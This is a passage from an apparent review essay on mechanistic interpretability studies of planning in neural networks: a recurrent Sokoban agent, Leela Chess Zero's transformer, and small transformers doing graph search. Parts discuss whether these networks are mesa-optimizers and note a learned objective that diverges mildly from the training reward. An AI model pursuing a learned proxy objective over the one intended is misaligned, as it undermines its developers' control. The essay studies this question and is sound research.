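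When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few steps, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues compared the process to parallel bidirectional search, though the evidence for this part of their account is a set of selected examples.

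The causal test used handmade levels with a short route and a long one. It steered the agent onto the long route by adding the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route and its direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. With these changes to the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

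Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one of them worked. This second measure allows for cases where a particular push would obviously ruin the level. Their probe could also predict box movements about 50 steps ahead.

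Even so, the researchers concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had failed to find a probe for the value of a plan, and the thinking time a level required did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. A network that kept a single draft plan and improved it step by step would produce much the same probe results.

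### How the network builds a path

The follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026, published at the ICLR machine learning conference), moved from analyzing the network's activations to analyzing its weights. The team inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. Each direction of movement has its own "path channels". If the box-right channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square when a box is there. A plan to go down and then right therefore appears as a line of activity in a down channel that continues, after the corner, in a right channel.

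Some channels mainly represent moves about ten to fifty steps away. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the later push in one of these long-term channels until the first box has passed, then moves it to a short-term channel.

The network builds its paths through several processes that run at the same time:

1. Kernels that read the board start short path fragments at the boxes, the agent and the targets.
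2. Extension kernels lengthen each fragment by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Other, weaker kernels turn corners by passing activity to the channel for another direction, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it.
3. Walls and targets add negative values that cancel any further extension.
4. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along it through the same extension kernels. The last few squares of the path fade, and a different branch can grow from an earlier junction.
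5. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest is left. The researchers call this winner-takes-all.

The extension kernels amount to part of a model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after a push.

A simplified calculation shows how the last process turns a slight preference into a choice. Suppose that the down and right channels have strengths d and r at the same square, and that each channel supports itself with weight s and suppresses the other with weight c:

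$$d' = s\,d - c\,r, \qquad r' = s\,r - c\,d.$$

Subtracting and adding the two equations gives

$$\frac{d' - r'}{d' + r'} = \frac{s + c}{s - c}\cdot\frac{d - r}{d + r}.$$

In the trained network, the average weights are about s = 0.5 and c = 0.2, so the gap between d and r, as a share of their total, grows by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, with each update. If d = 0.52 and r = 0.48, the gap starts at 4% of the total and grows to 9%, 22% and 51% over the first three updates. On the fourth update, r falls below zero. This sketch leaves out the real network's fresh input and nonlinear functions that keep the winner active.

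### Testing the account

The team tested pruning on a 20 by 20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned at a wall and hit a second wall. Negative values spread back towards the junction, and the other branch grew until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the blocked path was not pruned and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this change at suitable moments in 512 levels. It prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

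To test the winner-takes-all process, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes. Normally the activation for one route faded within a few steps, but both routes stayed active after the researchers removed the connections between the down and right channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how much the path channels matter overall. They erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps but kept what those channels could compute from the latest observations. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference, because doing the same to a random 37 of them still cut the rate by 41.3%.

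The team also tried to change the agent's next action by editing channels according to their labels. The results compare well with those of the 2024 probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success in changing the action |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels alone | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels alone | 53.2% |
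| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are the least surprising because these channels sit just before the output. The scores for box movement are more informative because those channels hold the plan. Agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, but the test also included cases where it was.

The account also helped the researchers repair a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where activity faded as a path grew longer and the two ends never met. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 by 40 version of the level with the misleading junction. With a factor of 1.4 on the same board, the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic.

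Four networks trained from different random starting points developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of mutual suppression, so the algorithm is not an accident of one training run. The description is still incomplete, because twenty-one channels have no clear label and the team cannot explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. The second gap is significant because the order in which the player moves the boxes often makes a level hard.

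### Is the strength of a path a value?

In planning programs, a value function estimates how good a position or plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of activity in the path channels serves as the network's value function. Dead ends weaken this activity, the extension kernels pass it along a path, and the network chooses the direction where it is strongest. They distinguish this value function from the network's "value head", a separate output that predicts future reward and is used in training.

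This learned value differs from the training reward. The reward is 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for removing a box from a target, and −0.1 for every step, so the network should prefer the shorter of two routes to the same target. Path strength, however, does not measure length. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares still to go. Both reached the target, but the network chose the longer route, which arrived with higher activity because of the way straight paths extend. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route.

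The rule is closer to "take the path that connects first" than to "take the shortest path". In ordinary play the two nearly always agree, because paths grow one square at a time and short ones usually connect sooner. The rule resembles the proxies in the 2019 paper, but the mismatch is mild. Six extra pushes reduce the reward by about 0.6, which is less than the agent gains by putting one box on a target. The researchers needed an artificial memory to expose the difference, and they call it benign.

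The name "value function" is debatable. A navigation program stores a route and its travel time separately, but in the DRC the same activity serves as both the path and its score, and the score of a whole path is spread over many squares. That may be why the 2024 search for a value probe found nothing. The slides for Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' ICLR talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function". The abstract of the conference version does not mention a value function and calls the algorithm "planning-like".

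### Does the network count as a mesa-optimizer?

In the 2025 version, Taufeeque and colleagues say without such reservations that their work answers "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. On a broad reading of the 2019 definition, they have a good case. The network holds rival paths for a box at the same time, and these are the candidates, although each is only part of a solution to the level. The paths' strengths act roughly as scores. The evidence for selection is particularly good, because the researchers found the connections that carry it out and showed that both paths survive without them.

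The explicit objective is harder to find. Some channels mark where the targets are, but the aim of getting boxes onto them is built into the kernels that start, extend and stop paths. Path strength counts as an objective under Hubinger's broad reading of the term. Under a stricter reading, the objective would have to be a criterion that researchers could change without changing the planning machinery. The team's main interventions altered paths and the weights that extend them, so they don't test whether the network has such a criterion.

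The range of goals is also narrow. The network can plan towards targets anywhere on the board, but nothing suggests that it could use the same machinery for a different goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets. One early reader of the team's work doubted that the network would behave as a utility maximizer, a system that consistently picks whatever scores best on a single measure. Some later results support this doubt. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes makes the network switch plans when the best solution doesn't justify the switch.

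The term "learned optimizer" has also been applied to a simpler network. A researcher trained a recurrent convolutional network to mark the path between two points in 9 by 9 mazes, then watched its output develop on a 33 by 33 maze. The network appeared to mark dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, and to spread these marks along the corridors. The marks spread past a junction only when a single branch was still undecided, a known method called dead-end filling. The researcher considered the network technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points, but too limited to reveal much about more capable ones. It is doubtful that the network meets even the 2019 definition, because the mazes had no loops, so only one path joined the two points and there were no alternatives to rank. The DRC does more, because it has to choose between several possible routes.

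The DRC is therefore a reasonable example of a small mesa-optimizer if one accepts path strength as its objective. It does not show that training produces the kind of coherent objective that would make a more capable system dangerous. The researchers also acknowledge that a transformer might learn a different algorithm. The DRC's design suits path-finding unusually well. Its channels have the same layout as the board, its kernels move information between neighboring squares, and it can apply them repeatedly until two paths meet. A transformer has no built-in board geometry and cannot reuse a layer within a forward pass.

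Recurrence may not be essential for planning, though. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet, a convolutional network that processes each board in a single pass through its layers. The DRC keeps a separate version of the plan, with its own path strengths, in each of its three layers. NicholasKees and janus had expected something similar in a transformer that searches.

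## A chess transformer that looks ahead

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network that plays chess very well while choosing each move in a single forward pass would have to learn something like tree search. Several networks now play this way, so researchers can test the guess. They have looked most closely at the network inside the program Leela Chess Zero. It represents moves two turns in the future, and these representations affect the move it makes now. It is much harder to establish whether the network compares one line of play with another.

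### What Leela's network learns from

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written Monte Carlo tree search. The network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who is winning in each position. The search tries continuations, returns most often to the promising ones, and plays the move it has visited most. To study the network alone, researchers switch off the search and use the network's top-ranked move.

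Most of these studies use a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. This transformer processes the 64 squares of the board instead of text tokens, and each square has its own vector in every layer. The policy output scores each legal move using the final vectors of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square), then converts the scores into probabilities. A separate value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

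Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how training ties this network to the search. Leela plays games against itself, and in each position the search records N(m), its number of visits to each move m. Training then pushes the network's probabilities π(m) towards the shares of those visits by minimizing

$$L = -\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'} N(m')}\,\log \pi(m).$$

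If the search spends 800 of its 1,000 visits on a knight move, the network is trained to give that move a probability of 80%. It learns to predict the result of a search without running the search, an example of amortized optimization. The hand-written search reduces the need for a learned one, but the network still gets a lower loss when it reproduces what the search would find. A small internal search might help it do that, and good heuristics would too.

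### Strong play without a tree search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how strong a chess player amortization can produce. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. They then trained transformers to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

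The team also used 10,000 chess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. Memorization can't explain the results, because only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in the training data.

| Player | Hand-written tree search | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | No | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy output only | No | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output only | No | 95.9% |
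| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 99.8% |

For the transformer in the first row, the surrounding code performs part of a search. It runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The full system therefore has candidates, scores and selection, but the loop that compares the candidates is outside the network. Leela's value output also requires outside code to choose a move, because it rates positions rather than moves. The code uses it to rate the position after each legal move. This method solves 7.3 percentage points more puzzles than the policy output does, which suggests that the policy output fails to pick some moves that even a one-move search would find.

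Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller transformer while keeping the number of parameters fixed. More layers give a network room for more successive steps of search. Puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with 2 layers to 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32. Layers beyond the eighth evidently added little. This is only weak evidence against learned search, because the deeper networks were also narrower, and gradient descent may have failed to find a deeper search that the architecture allowed.

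### A knight sacrifice seen from inside

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside Leela for representations of future moves. In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on the square g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The capture opens the column in front of the black king, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the knight's move is the first, the pawn's the second and the rook's the third. Someone who finds the sacrifice by calculating has to think of the rook on h4 before moving the knight. If the network does something similar, information about h4 should affect how strongly it prefers g6.

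Many puzzles are easy to guess from the look of the board, so the researchers filtered a set of 900,000. They discarded any puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, assigned more than 10% probability to one of the winning side's moves. They also required that Leela find those moves and that the opponent's reply be easy to predict, because an unpredictable reply would leave no single third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

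For activation patching, each puzzle needed a second board that was almost the same but had a different best move. The researchers tried hundreds of small changes, such as adding a pawn, and chose one that ruined the winning move for Leela but hardly affected the weaker network. In the example, the change is on h6. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced one square's vector in one layer with its vector from the altered board. In early layers, replacing h6 had the largest effect because that is where the boards differ. In late layers, replacing g6 did, because the network reads off the knight move's score there. But in the middle layers h4 stood out, although no piece moves there until two turns later.

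The same pattern appeared across the dataset. The researchers measured the log odds of the winning move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they excluded the altered square and the first move's target, then found which of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle. Those effects averaged only 0.55, which would reduce a probability from 50% to 37%.

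Each layer's attention has 24 parts, called heads, which separately move information between squares. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one by one, a head labeled L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. It often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, which in the example means from h4 to g6. The team set only this link to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect.

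The researchers also found heads that attend along the moves of a particular piece, 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that these heads help work out what a piece could do once it reaches its future square. In the example, the rook heads would carry the information that a rook on h4 attacks the king. To test this, they used puzzles whose solutions run beyond the third move and stopped the matching heads from carrying information out of that move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

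Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. Let t₁ be the first move's target, t₃ the third move's target, and h with a subscript the network's vector for that square. The probe learns two matrices, U and V, and computes

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big[(U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1})\big].$$

The probe scores every square y by how well its vector matches the vector at t₁, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. When t₁ is g6, the probe should pick h4. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, but only 15% of the time on an untrained copy of the network.

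The causal evidence here comes from patching and cutting links, because the probe has not worked for steering the network. Jenner told Filan, in the AXRP episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that removing the probe's direction from the activations often hurt the network's play, but random changes could hurt it about as much. The team had no results in which adding a direction made Leela switch to a move the researchers chose, though researchers could redirect the Sokoban agent that way. Jenner also said that the interventions have essentially no effect on some puzzles, even after all the filtering.

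### Longer lines and specialized heads

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves of a line (the starting player's third and fourth turns). Patching activations at the fifth move's target square often affected the choice of the first move. The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low but better than on an untrained network, and Cruz judged that move to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

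L12H12 also appears to bring information back from the fifth move, so the network reuses at least one mechanism at different distances. But the mechanism depends on the type of position. It matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's target square, as in the g6 puzzle. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't.

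A general search routine would not obviously need separate parts for lines with and without checkmate. The results look more like what *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted, a collection of partial mechanisms that each apply to certain inputs. But some of these mechanisms are fairly general, since they are reused across distances.

### Calculation or a familiar pattern?

A reader of Jenner's 2024 blog post about the paper accepted the measurements but doubted that they show look-ahead. Suppose a network learns from many games that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, its escape square is covered, and a rook or queen can reach the h-column. It later learns exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. The reader called this multi-move pattern recognition. Such a network would also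 depend on information about h4, so patching that square would hurt it as well.

The two kinds of network should play differently in positions unlike those in training. If no training game contained the bishop's block, a network that relies on the pattern would probably miss it and play the knight move anyway. A network that goes through the line move by move could find the block because it has learned how bishops move in general.

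Jenner thought the difference between pattern matching and look-ahead was a matter of degree. A network might learn the rule for these exact squares, for their mirror image, for any capture on g6, or for rook checkmates in general, and there is no obvious point where a broad enough pattern becomes look-ahead. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads as mechanisms that many positions share. The critic replied that the objection doesn't depend on a sharp boundary, because a network that was clearly matching patterns could still produce all of these results.

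The critic then tested Leela on composed chess problems, which people design to be surprising and hard to guess. The critic started with 193,704 problems from a German collection and removed those with unusual rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move, which left 1,895. Leela ranked the right first move highest in slightly more than half of these. It solved problems with longer checkmates more often than those with shorter ones, though the longer ones should have been harder if it had found the moves by calculating.

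Leela's value output barely reflected the solutions either. In checkmate problems, it put White's chance of winning at about 40% when Leela found the right move, however long the mate was, and at about 30% when Leela missed it. It also tended to predict a loss when White had far fewer pieces, even if Leela had picked the winning move. A player who had calculated a forced checkmate would be confident of winning regardless of the number of pieces.

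The result about length is the less convincing of the two. As the critic acknowledged, short problems probably have stranger first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves for a surprise. Ordinary puzzles show the opposite trend. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Leela network without search and found that its accuracy fell steadily from 99.6% on mates in one to 70.7% on mates in five. But this drop doesn't favor calculation over pattern recognition, because longer patterns are also rarer and harder to learn.

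The low confidence is better evidence, because it suggests that Leela often picks the right first move in composed problems without having calculated why it wins. Jenner largely agreed, and guessed that many of these problems are so hard that Leela finds the move partly by luck, because it happens to look natural. Puzzles that a weak network could solve were discarded for this reason, so that a correct answer would be evidence that Leela had detected the tactic. On the remaining puzzles, patching the third move's target also lowered the value output's estimate of winning, so the estimate did depend on information about the future move.

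The critic concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but accepted that the results are also consistent with look-ahead occasionally helping. Jenner thought the problems were too unusual to justify ruling out a substantial role for look-ahead. But he conceded that it may well account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the mechanisms Leela uses on the filtered puzzles.

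### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether, when look-ahead finds the solution, it determines the network's move. They adapted the logit lens, a method that applies a network's output stage to the activations of an earlier layer. Their version shows which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing.

Leela's preferred move often changes completely across the network's layers. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the preference shifts from queen moves to captures, then to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and reaches the winning knight sacrifice only at the end. This sequence could come from a search that tries one candidate after another or from a succession of better heuristics. The lens doesn't show that the network determined why each earlier move fails.

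In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but falls lower in later layers. Using the same kind of filter as Jenner and colleagues, the team collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The solution includes a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Some solutions are very short, including mates in two that even a little reliable look-ahead should find.

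Look-ahead still seems to work in these positions. The third move's target square again has an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and a probe can read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solves. Cutting the single link in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. The right move loses its top rank very late. In 63.4% of cases, it still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final multilayer perceptron must displace it.

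Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. They scored moves with hand-written measures from an older version of Stockfish, such as king safety, and found that Leela's late layers favor safer moves than its earlier layers do. They then steered the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although steering also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

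This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but steering probably does more than let the network play solutions it had already found. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves more often than ordinary games do, so a network that simply became more aggressive would do better on them.

Leela's training objective does not explain its mistakes on the forgotten puzzles. When the team ran the self-play search on them, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, so the loss would have favored that move over the one Leela plays if these positions had come up in training. The preference for safety is presumably useful in most games and carries over to positions where it is wrong. A researcher who found only the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it controlled the output would mispredict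 Leela's play in all of these puzzles.

### From one line to a comparison of lines

Jenner and colleagues claimed only look-ahead, not search, because they had studied positions with one clearly best line and had not tested whether Leela compares it with others. In the g6 puzzle, the network could look ahead without evaluating a second line. It might represent the knight's move, the pawn's capture and the rook's checkmate, and raise the probability of the knight's move because the line ends well. If the line failed, it could choose a safe move using a heuristic. It might also start from the attractive idea of a rook on h4 and work back to a move that makes it possible.

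Cruz tested for alternatives with 609 puzzles in which Leela divides its probability about evenly between two lines, A and B. Patching the target square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and the reverse also held. This suggests that the network represents both lines at once, so there is some evidence for candidates. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them. Suppose that only two moves have any real chance and that their scores before the softmax are a and b. The log odds of A are then

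$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = a - b.$$

Lowering b by 1 raises the log odds of A over B by 1, even if the network computed a without using any information about B. The output layer compares the scores of all legal moves this way in every position. A search would require the scores themselves to reflect where each line of play leads. Cruz acknowledged that the experiments could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

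Lin and colleagues reached a similar picture of the newer network using a different method. They broke its computation into many small features, each of which responds to something specific, such as the squares a rook defends. For each of the top two moves, they found the 100 features that influenced it most. On average, the two sets shared only about 7% of their features. In positions where Leela strongly preferred one move, removing an earlier feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67.1%, but those for the rival move by only 1.8%.

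The researchers call this parallel reasoning. The network seems to prepare more than one move at a time, but the low figure for rival moves means that their computations hardly interact before the output. The policy output encourages this separation because it scores each move from that move's own pair of squares.

An example from Lin and colleagues also shows how unreliable these scores can be. White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn from g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. A search that checked the result of each move would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

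The most direct evidence that the network compares moves is an informal test that Jenner described to Filan. The team set up a few positions in which two different first moves both led to checkmate. Disrupting the network's representation of one of these moves left its estimate of winning high. Disrupting both lowered the estimate by more than the two separate effects added together. This would happen if the network took the better of two options, as a search does, but also if it had learned that either of these patterns wins. The team never turned the test into a systematic experiment.

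None of these studies found an explicit objective. In his post, Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela represents its goal separately, so that someone could replace the goal and make it search for something else. He suspected that Leela does sometimes compare several lines, but with chess-specific methods full of heuristics, which would not require the network to represent the goal of winning. One proposed test was to retrain Leela on "helpmates", problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king. A network with a general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly, because only the goal has changed. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly by reusing patterns.

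## Small transformers trained to find paths in graphs

A network can find a good chess move by recognizing a familiar pattern, so it is hard to tell how much it looked ahead. Path-finding puzzles largely avoid this problem. Researchers can generate them at random, remove clues that would let a network guess the answer, and set how many steps ahead the answer lies. They can then measure how much search a network with a fixed number of layers can do.

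A graph consists of points (vertices) and links between them (edges). In most of these puzzles, the edges are arrows that lead in one direction only. The transformer receives a list of edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and has to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. For example:

```
            B → C → D → E  (goal)
          ↗
(start) A
          ↘
            F → G → H → I
```

The right answer is B. The arrows near A don't show this, because B and F each have one arrow in and one arrow out. The network has to follow the arrows forward from B and F, or backward from E, before it outputs any vertex.

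### Climbing a tree from the goal

In an early study of this kind, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 trees of 16 vertices each. A tree has one starting vertex, and exactly one arrow leads into every other vertex, as in the example. The network produced the path to the goal one vertex at a time, and got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

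The researchers found that it worked backward from the goal. On the example graph, the algorithm would run as follows:

1. The first layer attaches the origin of each arrow to its destination, so the position for E also holds D. It also copies the goal, E, to the last position, where the network produces its answer.
2. The second layer looks up the arrow into E and adds D to the last position. The third layer adds C, the fourth B and the fifth A.
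3. The network is currently at A, so B is the next step.

With six layers, the network can trace at most five arrows up from the goal this way. To test this explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of a layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same vertex at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head passes on only that vertex, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five arrows, the network performed nearly as well as before.

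For longer paths, the network also uses spare positions, such as commas, as working memory. At these "register tokens", it climbs from other vertices at the same time, and the last layers join the resulting fragments. When the researchers overwrote the register tokens after the fourth layer, predictions were unaffected on paths of up to four arrows, hardly changed on paths of five, and got worse on longer paths. The last two layers also contain a heuristic that favors neighbors of the current vertex that are not dead ends. This would not help at A, since neither B nor F is a dead end.

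This is a real algorithm with a heuristic as a fallback, but it involves little search. Only one arrow leads into each vertex of a tree, so climbing backward never requires a choice. On the example graph, the network could find B without checking F. The register tokens start from several places, but they help assemble one path rather than compare alternatives.

### Growing every reachable set at once

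In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used graphs in which no path returns to its start but several arrows can lead into the same vertex, so working backward can also lead to wrong turns. They rated each puzzle by its "lookahead", roughly the number of steps a solver must follow to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. The example graph has a lookahead of four.

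Performance depended heavily on the choice of training graphs. Ordinary random graphs seldom need a lookahead above two, and a network trained on them scored 93% at a lookahead of four but only 26% at five. The team therefore built a "balanced" set in which every lookahead up to 20 appeared equally often and simple heuristics were useless. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these puzzles, with up to 41 vertices each, scored at least 96% at every lookahead. Another network, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, still scored 96% at 14 but dropped to about 50% by 17.

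To recover the algorithm, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time to find the important ones, then used activation patching to see which vertices each of them depended on. They concluded that the network stores, for every vertex, a set of other vertices that can be reached from it. Each layer merges the set at one vertex with the set at another vertex on its outer edge. The recurrent Sokoban network extended its paths by one square at a time, but merging can double the distance covered with each layer:

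| Steps covered | Set at B | Set at F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C | F, G |
| 2 | B, C, D | F, G, H |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | F, G, H, I |

By the last row, the goal E is in B's set but not in F's. The team found this path-merging algorithm in at least 92% of the puzzles it examined at each lookahead, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network. The trained network did not always merge the largest sets available, which helps explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at lookaheads just beyond 14.

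Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of up to about 50 vertices, using 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, networks with 60.4 million parameters learned the task no more reliably than networks with 0.9 million. The team took this as a sign that scale alone would not produce robust search, but left open that much larger models might behave differently. That possibility deserves some weight, because their largest network was tiny compared with language models.

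### What depth allows and what training finds

The layers themselves allow a good deal of search. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which vertices are connected as long as no connected pair is more than 3^L edges apart. The limit is 9 edges for two layers and 27 for three. The range triples with each layer because attention combines a query, a key and a value, each of which can span the distance covered so far. The paper also proves that no such network with nonnegative weights is right on every graph beyond this limit.

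In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied how many layers a transformer needs to decide connectivity in graphs of any size. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no fixed number is enough, but the number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the graph's size. In their construction, 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices and 80 for about 2.1 billion, so every two extra layers double the size of graph it can handle. Depth alone would therefore not stop a large language model from searching sizable graphs in one forward pass.

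Trained networks often fall short of these limits. A three-layer transformer in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) followed chains of three facts perfectly, but its accuracy was 46.1% on chains of four and 25.1% on chains of five. In theory, it could follow four only if the facts came in a suitable order. Ye and colleagues' two-layer network was nearly perfect on random graphs with 20 vertices, but failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, even though those chains are nine edges long, within the theoretical range. The network had learned to guess that two vertices are connected if both have many edges. Some of the training graphs were beyond the network's range, and these had reinforced the guess. When the researchers removed them, the network learned the proper algorithm.

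Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how deep a search networks can discover if every training puzzle has the same depth. Their graphs look like the example, with equal branches leading out from the start. The networks had to name the first step without writing any reasoning, and Xu and colleagues counted a depth as reached if a network did better than chance:

| Model | Greatest depth reached |
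|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer could not learn graphs with branches of four, such as the example, although Saparov and colleagues' small networks handled 20 steps. This is probably because Saparov and colleagues mixed easy and hard puzzles. Once a network can search two steps, it needs only one more round of the same computation to go further. If it is trained only on deep puzzles, it gets no useful signal until the whole procedure works. The 2019 paper described this problem of reachability.

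Other results in the same study support this explanation. Language models trained directly on branches of depth six, seven or eight never beat chance, but the best models trained on shorter branches did so at depths up to eight. When the intermediate steps were written out, models learned to solve twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from prompting alone, so further training might raise it.

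### The 2026 graph-search theorem

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) combines written steps with look-ahead inside each forward pass. Its transformer performs depth-first search and writes down every vertex it visits. It follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then backs up and tries another. If the goal in the example were I and the search tried neighbors in alphabetical order, it would go down to E, return to A and then go down to I, which takes 12 moves instead of 4. Look-ahead avoids this detour if the network can detect at A that only F leads to I.

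Ma and Sojoudi proved that for every k ≥ 3, there is a k-layer transformer with a look-ahead horizon of

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}.$$

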